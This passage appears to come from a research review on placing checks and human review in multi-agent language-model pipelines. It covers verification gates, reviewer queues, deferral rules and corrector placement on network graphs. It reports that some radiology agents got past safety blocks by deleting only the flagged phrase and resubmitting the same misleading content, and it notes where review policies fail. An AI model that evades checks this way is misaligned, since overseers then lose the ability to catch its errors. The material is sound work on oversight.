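Singh and Pawar's experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, because the gated pipeline also had three checks instead of one, and its gates could correct errors while the end check could only detect them. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing made the difference, on the grounds that the checks used the same tools and only their placement varied. The end check could not change the report, so its 2.3-point advantage over no checks is probably due to chance.

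A fairer test would let the end check send reports back for correction, and would also try a single gate in each position. This end check might do fairly well, since the number-matching program still found 67% of the altered figures at the last stage. But fixing the errors it found would take more effort, because several agents might have to redo their work.

The design also favours early gates because every error entered right after the researcher. In the four-stage example, this is like setting the error rate of stages 2 to 4 to zero, which makes a check after stage 1 best (0.80, against 0.48 after stage 2). The experiment is good evidence that gates with access to the correct figures can stop a wrong figure that enters early. It can't show how many of the analyst's or writer's own mistakes an early gate would miss.

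Singh and Pawar consider the third gate, between the writer and the reviewer, poor value. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, and all three together flagged 76.9%. They attribute the extra 1.5 points to the third gate, but that is the combined gain from the second and third gates. They also report that the third gate flagged only 10.7% of the altered figures, and conclude that nearly 90% had become almost impossible to recover. But the 10.7% is a share of all 346 altered figures, and only about 85 of them were still in the writer's text. The gate flagged 37, so it may have caught over 40% of the altered figures that remained.

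Flagging a figure also didn't guarantee its removal. The following table shows the share of altered figures still present after each agent.

| Output of | No checks | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Many figures that the first gate had flagged were still in the analyst's text, and the largest drop came after the second gate. So the later gates may have helped mainly by repeating warnings that an agent had ignored. If altered figures had disappeared between the writer and the reviewer at the same rate as in the runs without checks, about 23% would have survived instead of 16%. By this rough estimate, the third gate accounted for only about 6 points of the total 44.5-point reduction, though that is more than the 1.5 points in the paper.

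All these counts relied on matching numbers, so an altered figure would count as gone if the writer dropped it but kept a growth rate calculated from it.

The fall in rated quality from 4.16 to 3.93 is hard to interpret. Runs with an end check scored 4.44 even though that check could not affect the text, so differences of about 0.3 can apparently arise without a real cause. The rating also covered only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well. The gates may still have made the reports worse, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught a figure, the agent removed it without putting in the correct one, which left a gap. Only one of the 266 was a false alarm.

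### Which stage makes the mistakes

Whether early gates would work as well outside such an experiment depends on where errors start. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured this in a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic. All three answered each multiple-choice question, and the later agents saw the earlier answers, so Barrak could count how often an agent corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. The study tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 programming, logic and school-exam questions.

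Planners made most of the errors that reached the end of the pipeline. Their error rate ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on programming to 40.5% for GPT-4o on exam questions. Later agents corrected more answers than they made wrong, whichever model filled the role.

| Model | Executor repaired | Executor spoiled | Critic repaired | Critic spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
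| Claude Sonnet | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

If these are shares of all questions, which seems likely, the net gain in accuracy is the repaired share minus the spoiled share. Claude gained 9.8 points as an executor but only 1.1 as a critic, so an operator might do better to replace a Claude critic with a check against outside evidence.

The table is not enough to support Barrak's description of Gemini as a weak corrector, because Gemini had few errors to repair as an executor. It followed a Claude planner once and another Gemini twice, while Claude followed the error-prone GPT-4o in one of its three combinations.

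The planner's large share of the blame is also partly due to the counting rule. When the planner's answer was wrong and no later agent repaired it, the planner got the blame, even if the others would have made the same mistake on their own. Still, executors spoiled at most 1.3% of answers, a much smaller share than most planners got wrong. By the reasoning in the four-stage example, this favours a check after the planner. The case for checking there is weaker when the executor is good at repairs, because a check after the executor doesn't spend money on errors it would have fixed anyway. This reason to check later mostly disappears in a pipeline like the heat pump system, where later agents lack the evidence to make repairs.

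A structured format for handoffs can also help. Barrak compared pipelines that simply passed on each answer with pipelines that validated each answer and passed it on in a fixed format. With the structured approach, three copies of Claude went from 61% to 98% on the programming questions, but several other combinations barely changed or did slightly worse. The structured pipelines cost about two to three times as much as a single model. Gemini was already strong alone, and three copies of it scored at most about 1 point higher on any of the three question sets.

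Handoffs could also keep each figure with its source, so that errors don't become harder to find. In the four-stage example with free repair, a check at the end would then be worth 3.20 instead of 1.74. Singh and Pawar suggest such handoffs but didn't test them.

### Checks before an entry in a patient's record

It makes sense to place a check before actions that are hard to undo once others rely on them, wherever the error began. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested checks just before an agent wrote to a simulated hospital system, sent a query or reported a task as complete. Each run used a single agent. Six models worked through 48 invented cases, 43 of which also had a version with a misleading outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

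The team compared ordinary access permissions with two added layers. The first was a set of 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited source existed and was current. The second was a language model that compared each proposed entry with the documents available to the agent. The team ran each arrangement 546 times and counted an error as serious if it could have immediately affected a patient's care.

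| Checks | Runs with a serious error | Blocked actions | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | none | none |
| With rules | 16.7% | 196 | 64% |
| With rules and a model | 13.2% | 595 | 68% |

Together, the two layers reduced serious errors by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The rules alone reduced them by 2.8 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5, so the rules may have had no effect. Adding the model reduced errors by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). These averages come from exploratory analyses that combined all six agents. The effect was too small to measure reliably for any one agent.

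Using both layers caused about 12 unnecessary blocks for every run spared a serious error. These blocks did little damage in this study because agents could revise a blocked action and try again. The share of tasks completed correctly didn't fall detectably. If each block went to a person instead, they would spend most of their time on entries that were already correct.

Justified blocks didn't always solve the problem either. In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a serious error remained. Sometimes the agent deleted only the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the same misleading content.

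The agent made 45% of the serious errors when writing its entry and 55% when reporting the task as complete. It made none while reading documents, largely because only a written statement could count as an error. In the cases with a misleading document, agents had opened that document before 85% of the serious errors, and 58% of the false statements cited it as their source. A check that compared outside documents with the hospital's own reports might have exposed the conflict before the agent relied on the misleading one. Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging such conflicts but didn't test this.

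Replacing the small checking model, Gemma-4-31B, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents didn't reduce serious errors. Sonnet blocked about half as many actions, but a similar share of its blocks were unnecessary. It probably didn't help because it read the same documents as the agent, including the misleading one. The gates in the financial pipeline had the correct figures to compare with, and they removed nearly three quarters of the errors that would otherwise have survived, while the radiology checks removed about a third. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but if a checker sees only what the agent saw, giving it independent evidence would probably help more than moving it to another stage.

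## Deciding what people should review

Unnecessary blocks like those in the radiology study take more time to handle if a person has to look at each one. People can consult evidence that the agents don't have, but the operator has to decide which messages and actions are worth a reviewer's time.

### The value of a review

The value of having a person review a message or action is

chance that it is wrong × chance that the reviewer notices × loss avoided downstream − cost of the reviewer's time − expected cost of wrongly blocked work.

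The loss avoided downstream depends on which agents would read the message and rely on it. When reviewer time is the main limit, the operator should start with the reviews that have the highest value per minute. The table compares two messages from the heat pump system, using invented numbers and assuming the reviewer catches 80% of errors. It leaves out the two costs at the end of the formula.

| Message | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Minutes to review | Value | Value per minute |
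|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote on subsidies | 0.20 | 1 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Sales total | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

The sales total comes first, although the footnote is four times as likely to be wrong.

If every minute of the reviewer's time costs the same, including that cost doesn't change the order of review, only where the operator should stop. At 0.05 per minute, the sales total is worth reviewing and the footnote isn't. Wrongly blocked work can matter more than the reviewer's time. If the reviewer blocks 10% of correct messages and each wrong block costs 2, the expected cost for the footnote is 0.80 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.16, which cancels the whole benefit of reviewing it.

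*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula and notes that ranking reviews by value per minute is only an approximation when reviews can't be split. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes left and can do either one six-minute review worth 0.60 or two five-minute reviews worth 0.45 each. The longer review has the higher value per minute, but the two shorter ones are worth 0.90 together. Over a full day of short reviews, this effect is small.

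Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 reviews. Both rankings, by risk alone and by review value, selected almost entirely wrong answers. But the value ranking selected about 102 errors that could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 43 for the risk ranking.

No people took part in this test. The team used fixed rules to determine which errors counted as corrected and assumed in advance how correctable each type of error was. The value ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim. A person could at least have blocked those answers, but the scoring gave no credit for blocking.

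### Sending people what the model doubts

A simpler policy is to send people whatever the model is least sure of. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model answers by itself when its confidence reaches a threshold and defers to a human otherwise. This policy would send the footnote before the sales total, because it ignores the size of the loss. It also ignores whether the person is likely to do better than the model.

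Research on learning to defer takes the person's accuracy into account. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the best rule gives each case to the decision-maker with the lowest total of expected loss and consultation fee. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and the fee for asking a person is 0.10. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the person has a 5% chance, the person should decide, because 0.05 + 0.10 is less than 0.20. On a harder case, where the chances are 40% for the model and 35% for the person, the model should decide, because 0.35 + 0.10 is more than 0.40. The model keeps the second case even though it is more likely to be wrong there than on the first.

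Nobody knows these probabilities for a new case, so researchers train a router on past cases. The number of mistakes the router makes changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) proposed a smooth substitute that leads to the best deferral decisions if training minimises it fully. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also covers adding a router to an already trained model, which is the usual situation for a company that rents its models.

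Most of this work studies one model and one human, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes. Applying it to a network of agents would require data on how much harm each wrong message did downstream, and that harm can change whenever the operator rearranges the agents.

Uncertainty is also a poor guide when models are confident and wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, on 500 questions that require several facts. The model gave a confidence above 0.5 for 84.8% of its wrong answers, so sending people only the answers at or below 0.5 would have missed those errors. Further training reduced the share to 13.3%. But better confidence scores can't save much reviewer time if the model is usually wrong. After the training, it still answered only 28% of the questions correctly,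 so people would have had to review at least 312 of the 500 answers under the same rule.

Asking a model not to answer when it is unsure may not work either. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), code models still produced wrong programs when researchers told them to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise say they didn't know.

In a network, an agent can also be right to be confident in its own step and still pass on an error. The analyst in the heat pump example divided correctly, so an accurate confidence score for its arithmetic would have been high.

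If people review only doubtful answers, they may never find out that a system's confidence scores are wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single model whose accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first. Only answers sent to an expert are checked. If the first few answers at some level happen to be correct, the system may start accepting every answer at that level, which leaves no way to get further evidence about its accuracy there. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy, so that some answers still go to the expert until there is enough evidence. The analysis assumes that experts are always right.

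### When reviewers fall behind

Suppose a reviewer can clear an average of 12 items an hour. If items arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(12 − arrivals per hour) hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to clear an item |
|---|---|
| 9 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes |
| 12 or more | grows without limit |

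Each extra item also delays the others. At 10 arrivals an hour, the items that arrive in an hour spend a total of 300 minutes waiting and under review. At 11, they spend 660 minutes. The extra item takes five minutes to review but adds 360 minutes to the total, so the value formula should weigh time more heavily as the queue gets busier.

Variation in review times makes the delay worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to human review of AI output:

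average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The wait doesn't include the review. If 95% of reviews took 2 minutes and 5% took 62, the average would still be 5 minutes, but at 9 arrivals an hour, an item would take 64 minutes to clear instead of 20. AI output could easily produce this pattern, because most drafts need only a quick look while a few need hours of repair.

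In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers with a long queue do best to check fewer items and spend less time on each, because every minute spent on one item delays the rest. They therefore become less likely to notice an error as their load rises. This result is theoretical, with no data on how real reviewers respond.

Saketos and colleagues similarly adjust the threshold for asking an expert to the backlog. Their system asks only if the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the fee plus a penalty for the extra waiting. In tests with Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, this helped when reviews piled up but not when experts finished each one before the next question arrived. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that keeping a backlog bounded requires a limit on what enters the queue. Limiting the reviewer's hours isn't enough, because items would still accumulate.

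### Holding work or letting it continue

While a message waits for review, the operator can hold the work that depends on it or let that work continue. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and the reviewer rejects 10% of messages. Holding delays the work by 20 minutes every time, while continuing wastes 20 minutes of the agents' work in one case out of ten, or 2 minutes on average. Continuing is usually better if the system can discard the work, but not if an agent could send a payment or deliver the report in the meantime. A long wait also lets an error reach more agents, and late corrections can make a network unstable (see "Choosing which agents to tie to the truth").

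*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets later agents work while a verifier checks an earlier output. If the verifier changes the output substantially, the system rolls back the dependent work. This shortened the average time until all checks were complete by 22% on instruction-following tasks, 31% on mathematics and 49% on coding. These savings were measured with language models as verifiers, which cause much shorter waits than human reviewers would. Rollbacks can also mean redoing a lot of work. For code and mathematics, the team found no quick way to tell whether a revised answer meant the same as the original, so every revision led to a full rollback.

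Work can also continue unchecked because reviewers can't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged code changes per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

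| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The backlog cleared because more changes skipped commented human review, which brought the 90th-percentile time for all changes down from its peak. Review itself didn't get faster: for changes that received a commented human review, the 90th-percentile time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and it was still around 73 hours in 2026.

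He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy with bug fixes after merging AI-written code. Many of the skipped reviews may have had little value. But these measures miss security problems, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, and a reviewer who approves without a comment may still have read the code carefully. The evidence also comes from one company whose developers used AI coding tools, not from a network of agents. Public projects show a similar pattern, though. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated changes on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

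### How many errors people catch

The reviewer in the heat pump example catches 80% of errors, which may be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible tests but violated a requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 defects of this kind (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the work needs a second review.

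Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, which affects the ranking. If the reviewer caught 75% of errors in footnotes but only 8% of errors in sales totals, reviewing the footnote would be worth 0.030 per minute and the sales total 0.008, so the footnote would come first. It might be better to give the sales total to someone else, or to give the reviewer the official table. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people.

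Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that longer reviews catch more defects.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests. They fixed 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. This comparison includes only 18 people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

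Better displays don't necessarily help people judge more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, who checked the work of an agent that controls a web browser. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer of the heat pump report could make the same mistake, because every step after researcher A's was reasonable.

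None of these experiments had people review the messages that agents send one another. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight of AI is either mainly conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Operators can measure what share of errors their own reviewers catch by adding messages with known errors to the review queue.

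### What four review policies miss

Operators often use a simple rule to choose what people see. The table applies four such rules to the heat pump system.

| Policy | What a person reviews | How the false 420,000 could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Every irreversible action | The finished report, before it goes to the client | The report no longer contains the figure |
| Hubs | The coordinator's messages | The error starts with a researcher |
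| Random sampling of 5% | One message in 20, from any agent | The sample probably leaves out researcher A's message |
| Escalation by uncertainty | Messages with low confidence | Researcher A may be confident in the miscopied number |

**Reviewing every irreversible action** focuses people on the mistakes that are hardest to repair, but it can generate so many approval requests that people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only incidents, so they can't show how often approval requests prevented harm.

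A reviewer may also lack the context to judge a single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, sending a file to a supplier could be harmless unless another agent has just added customer data to it.

Operators can reduce approval requests by making more actions harmless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, cut these requests by 84%. This works only if the sandbox has the right restrictions.

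**Reviewing at hubs** makes sense if errors there reach more agents, as they did in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Ro and colleagues' results are less favourable. When they introduced faults into more than 100 automatically generated workflows, faults in the last step reduced final accuracy the most, followed by faults in the first step. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs mattered more, but the number of agents that read a step's output made little difference.

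Both results can be right because Xie and colleagues counted how many agents an error reached, not how many final answers were wrong. The last step was the most vulnerable, as expected, since no later step can repair its faults. Ro and colleagues placed verifiers at the last step, the first step and the steps with the most inputs, in that order. This produced more accurate results than placing the same number of verifiers randomly or at even intervals. The full system improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% over no verification, but some of its verifiers used a much larger model than the agents did, so part of the gain may have come from that model's better answers.

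**Random sampling** catches few errors directly. With a 5% sample and a reviewer who notices 80% of errors, it catches 4%. Its main advantage is that it includes confident answers and agents that nobody suspects, so it can show where the other policies are failing. It may also discourage deliberate misconduct (see "Hostile and committed agents"). Targeting the sample doesn't always help much. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) compared a method that targets the tasks where human labels are most informative with one that spreads labels evenly. To produce equally accurate estimates, the targeted method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison, but only 4.5% fewer in another.

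**Escalation by uncertainty** helps when low confidence predicts errors that a person can fix. The uncertainty scores are more useful for estimating the chance of error in the value formula than for deciding alone what people review, because the formula also includes the loss from an error and the reviewer's ability. Estimating that chance still requires people to review some confident answers.

An operator could hold irreversible actions for review, rank other messages by value per minute and keep a tenth of the reviewer's time for random checks. At 12 reviews an hour, that tenth would be about 190 random checks in a month of 20 eight-hour days. If the reviewer found errors in 5% of them, the rate of errors the reviewer can detect would probably be between about 3 and 9%. But if the reviewer noticed only 39% of errors, as in the coding study, a 5% finding would imply an actual error rate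 of about 13%.

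## Choosing which agents to tie to the truth

A reviewer who corrects one message helps only the agents that rely on it. In some systems, though, agents discuss a question over several rounds and keep revising their answers. An operator can give one of these agents a corrector, a model that has verified evidence and responds in every round, and that agent's better answers also improve its neighbours' answers. An operator who can supply only a few correctors must choose which agents get them.

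### A model of agents that revise together

In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, Itkin analyses this choice for networks in which every link runs both ways. Each agent's view is a single number, such as an estimate of sales growth, and its error e is the difference between that number and the truth.

Several forces act on agent i. Its neighbours pull it towards their own views. A common pull κ draws every agent towards the truth, for example because each has some evidence of its own. A corrector adds a further pull of strength w_i towards the truth. Finally, a constant push g_i, such as a faulty source, moves the agent away from the truth. The agents settle where these forces balance:

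Σ_j (e_i − e_j) + κ × e_i + w_i × e_i = g_i, summed over the neighbours j of agent i.

A corrector of strength κ = 3 therefore counts as much as three neighbours that are always right, and one of strength κ = 0.1 counts a tenth as much as one such neighbour.

The sum in this equation comes from a table called the graph Laplacian, L. It has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and 0 elsewhere. For a star with four leaves, it is:

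| | Hub | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leaf 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaf 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix M is formed by adding κ to every diagonal entry and also adding w_i to the diagonal entry of each agent i that has a corrector. The balance equations then become M × e = g, so the errors are e = M⁻¹ × g. Column i of M⁻¹ gives the error that a push of 1 on agent i causes in each agent.

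With κ at 0.1 and no correctors, a push of 1 on one leaf produces an error of 2.69 in that leaf, 1.96 in the hub and 1.78 in each of the other leaves. A corrector of strength 3 at the hub reduces these errors to 1.15, 0.26 and 0.24.

Itkin scores a placement by H, the trace of M⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries), where lower is better. Each diagonal entry is the error an agent ends up with when it receives a push of 1 itself. In the star, this error is 2.16 for the hub and 2.69 for each leaf, so H is 12.92.

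### What one more corrector adds

A corrector at agent i lowers H by

Δ_i = w_i × (sum of the squared entries in column i of M⁻¹) / (1 + w_i × the diagonal entry in column i).

M includes the correctors already in place. The formula follows from a standard rule for updating an inverse when one diagonal entry changes. The numerator is large when a push on agent i would move many agents a long way. For the hub, the squared entries add up to 20.03 and the diagonal entry is 2.157, so a corrector of strength 3 gains 3 × 20.03 / (1 + 3 × 2.157) = 8.04. Even an infinitely strong corrector there would gain only 9.29.

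The table gives the gains for correctors of strength 3 at two values of κ.

| | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H without correctors | 12.92 | 2.67 |
| Gain from a first corrector at the hub | 8.04 | 0.33 |
| Gain from a first corrector at a leaf | 6.82 | 0.42 |
| Gain from a leaf after the hub | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Gain from a second leaf after a first leaf | 2.26 | 0.40 |

When κ is 0.1, little holds the group to the truth, and 10 of the 12.92 comes from all five agents drifting together. Any first corrector removes most of this drift, and one at the hub removes more because it influences every leaf directly. Adding a corrector at a leaf afterwards gains only 1.05 because most of the drift is already gone.

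When κ is 1, agents stay closer to the truth on their own, and most of an agent's error comes from pushes on that agent. Four neighbours steady the hub, but only one steadies a leaf, so a corrector helps more at a leaf. With correctors of this strength, the best position changes from the hub to a leaf when κ rises above about 0.55.

Always checking the hub is therefore sound only if agents depend heavily on one another. An operator can test this by planting a harmless error in one leaf and seeing how much of it reaches another. In the model, the second leaf ends up with an error 66% as large when κ is 0.1, which would favour checking the hub, and 14% as large when κ is 1, which would favour checking the leaves.

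### Why a greedy choice works

There are more than two million ways to place five correctors among 50 agents. A greedy method avoids comparing them all by choosing the corrector with the largest gain, recalculating the other gains and repeating, which takes 240 calculations here. In the star with κ at 0.1, it chooses the hub and then a leaf. Their total gain of 9.10 is the highest possible for a pair, just ahead of 9.07 for two leaves.

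The greedy method has a guarantee because the reduction in H is submodular, meaning that a corrector's gain never grows as the operator adds others. If S contains every corrector in R and perhaps more, then

Δ_i(R) ≥ Δ_i(S) for any agent i without a corrector in S.

Before language models, engineers studied this problem as leader selection. They asked which robots or sensors in a network to hold to a desired state so that the others would follow. *Minimizing Convergence Error in Multi-Agent Systems via Leader Selection* (2013) proves a similar property using random walks, which start at an agent and keep stepping to a neighbour. A leader influences the starting agent only through walks that reach that leader. A new leader adds only the walks that would not have reached an existing leader, so it adds less when there are already more leaders.

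Itkin's proof relies on M⁻¹ having no negative entries. This means a push that makes one agent's estimate too high never makes another's too low, so the effects of two correctors partly overlap. Itkin found no violations of diminishing returns in 6,000 random tests, but found about 170 in 6,000 tests on matrices without this structure. Real agents may also lack this structure, since some of the models that Dhayalkar tested moved away from their peers.

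The guarantee follows from submodularity. Suppose the best set of k correctors would reduce H by 10. At least one of them would then reduce H by 10/k or more on its own, and the greedy method's first choice does at least as well. By the same reasoning, each later choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to 10. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is 25% for two correctors, 32% for four and never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction.

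The guarantee applies to the reduction in H, not to H itself. If the best placement lowered H from 12.92 to 2.92, the greedy method might leave it at 6.60. Typical results are probably much better. Mackin and Patterson (2017), in *Submodular Optimization for Consensus Networks with Noise-Corrupted Leaders*, describe a network where the greedy method placed four leaders with an error of 3.09, compared with a best possible 3.00. Swapping leaders one at a time then reduced the greedy method's error to 3.05.

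The greedy method may also be only slightly better than simpler rules. Itkin's *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares placements of eight correctors in a chain of three tightly connected groups of five agents. The greedy method lowered H from 9.1 to 2.3, and random placement lowered it to 2.5 on average. Choosing the agents with the most links did worst, at 2.9.

Much of this theory is older than Itkin's work. *A Supermodular Optimization Framework for Leader Selection under Link Noise* (2012) already gave the 63% guarantee for a related measure of error. Mackin and Patterson had allowed each leader its own strength, with essentially the same measure as H, although Itkin presents the proof for correctors of different strengths as new. Itkin's addition is a budget, and stronger correctors use up more of it.

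When correctors differ in cost, repeatedly buying the one with the largest gain per dollar can give a poor result. Suppose the budget is $100, one corrector costs $1 and gains 1, and another costs $100 and gains 90. Buying the first, which has the larger gain per dollar, leaves too little money for the second. To restore the 63% guarantee, Itkin uses a method that Sviridenko published in 2004. It tries every starting set of up to three correctors, extends each by gain per dollar and keeps the best result. With 25 agents, there are 2,625 such starting sets. A shortcut from Leskovec and colleagues (2007), who studied how to detect outbreaks in networks, reduces the computation. A corrector's gain can only shrink as others are added, so a gain calculated earlier is an upper limit on the current one and often doesn't need to be recalculated.

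The guarantee covers only the choice of which agents receive correctors. Mackin and Patterson warn that earlier proofs of diminishing returns for adding links between agents contained a mistake, and that many of these link-adding problems don't have diminishing returns. An operator who wants to rewire a network therefore can't count on the 63% guarantee.

### Choosing the right measure of error

H is the right measure if fresh random disturbances keep hitting every agent. According to Itkin, the total variance of the errors is then H/2 in a continuous version of the model without delay. But a faulty source usually pushes in the same direction for a whole run. If such pushes vary randomly across runs, are unrelated to one another and are equally large on average, the expected total squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of M⁻¹.

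These two measures can give different best positions for a corrector. In the star with κ at 1, a leaf is better by H, but the hub is better by the sum of squares, which falls from 1.78 to 1.28 with a corrector at the hub and to 1.32 with one at a leaf. By the sum of squares, a leaf is better only when κ exceeds about 1.2. Itkin gives a six-agent example in which the pair of correctors with the lower H has the higher squared error.

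Itkin's guarantee therefore doesn't cover mean-square error, but an operator could apply the greedy method directly to the sum of squares. Mai and Abed (2018), in *Optimizing Leader Influence in Networks through Selection of Direct Followers*, proved that every entry of the inverse matrix has diminishing returns, and so does any increasing, convex function of the entries. The sum of squares is such a function because the entries are never negative, so the 63% guarantee should hold for it too.

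Mai and Abed's proof also works for one-way links, provided that every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents. The heat pump system meets this condition because the writer's draft returns to the coordinator. Itkin leaves open whether the guarantee holds for one-way links, but Mai and Abed's result covers this case because H is a sum of entries of the inverse matrix.

H is a poor measure in such networks, though, because it counts only an agent's response to pushes on itself. In a one-way chain with κ at 0.1, a corrector of strength 3 at the first agent lowers H by 9.68, whether one agent or a hundred follow it. The sum of squares includes the later agents' errors. Mai and Abed's measure does too, by adding up every agent's distance from the leader's view, and it lets the operator give some agents more weight.

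All these measures average over where faults occur. An attacker would choose the most damaging place, and the worst case depends on the smallest eigenvalue of M. That quantity doesn't have diminishing returns, so the greedy guarantee doesn't apply to it. In more than 90% of the random networks Itkin examined, the placement with the lowest H differed from the best placement for the worst case. A separate model, in which agents follow the majority and some repeat a planted falsehood, leads to a different rule (see "Hostile and committed agents").

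### Many medium correctors or one strong one

An operator with a fixed budget might buy one strong model or several weaker ones to serve as correctors. Suppose each unit of strength costs the same and the budget covers five units. In a five-agent mesh with κ at 0.1, H is 10.78 without correctors. One corrector of strength 5 lowers H to 2.29, but five correctors of strength 1 lower it to 1.56. A single corrector would need a strength of about 63 to match the five, because each extra unit of strength at the same agent lowers H by less than the one before.

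Itkin proves a general result for meshes. Write w(c) for the strength that a corrector of cost c provides. If w is concave, so that each additional dollar buys no more strength than the last, the best plan is to spread the budget equally over all the agents. The proof that a single strong corrector is best requires strength to rise very steeply with cost:

(N + κ + w) × w″ ≥ 3 × (w′)²,

where N is the number of agents, w′ is the slope of the curve and w″ is the rate at which the slope increases. A curve that bends upward only slightly still favours spreading. The model has no fixed cost for each corrector, such as retrieving and reading the evidence, which would favour buying fewer.

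To find out what real curves look like, Itkin tested models from the Qwen3 family on 200 factual questions. He gave each model the evidence, a correct answer and a plausible false one, and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Guessing would score 0.50. In a second test, he asked the models what a short program would print.

| Model size in billions of parameters | Fact checking | Code tracing |
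|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 4 | about 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 8 | about 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 14 | about 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 32 | about 0.96 | about 0.72 |

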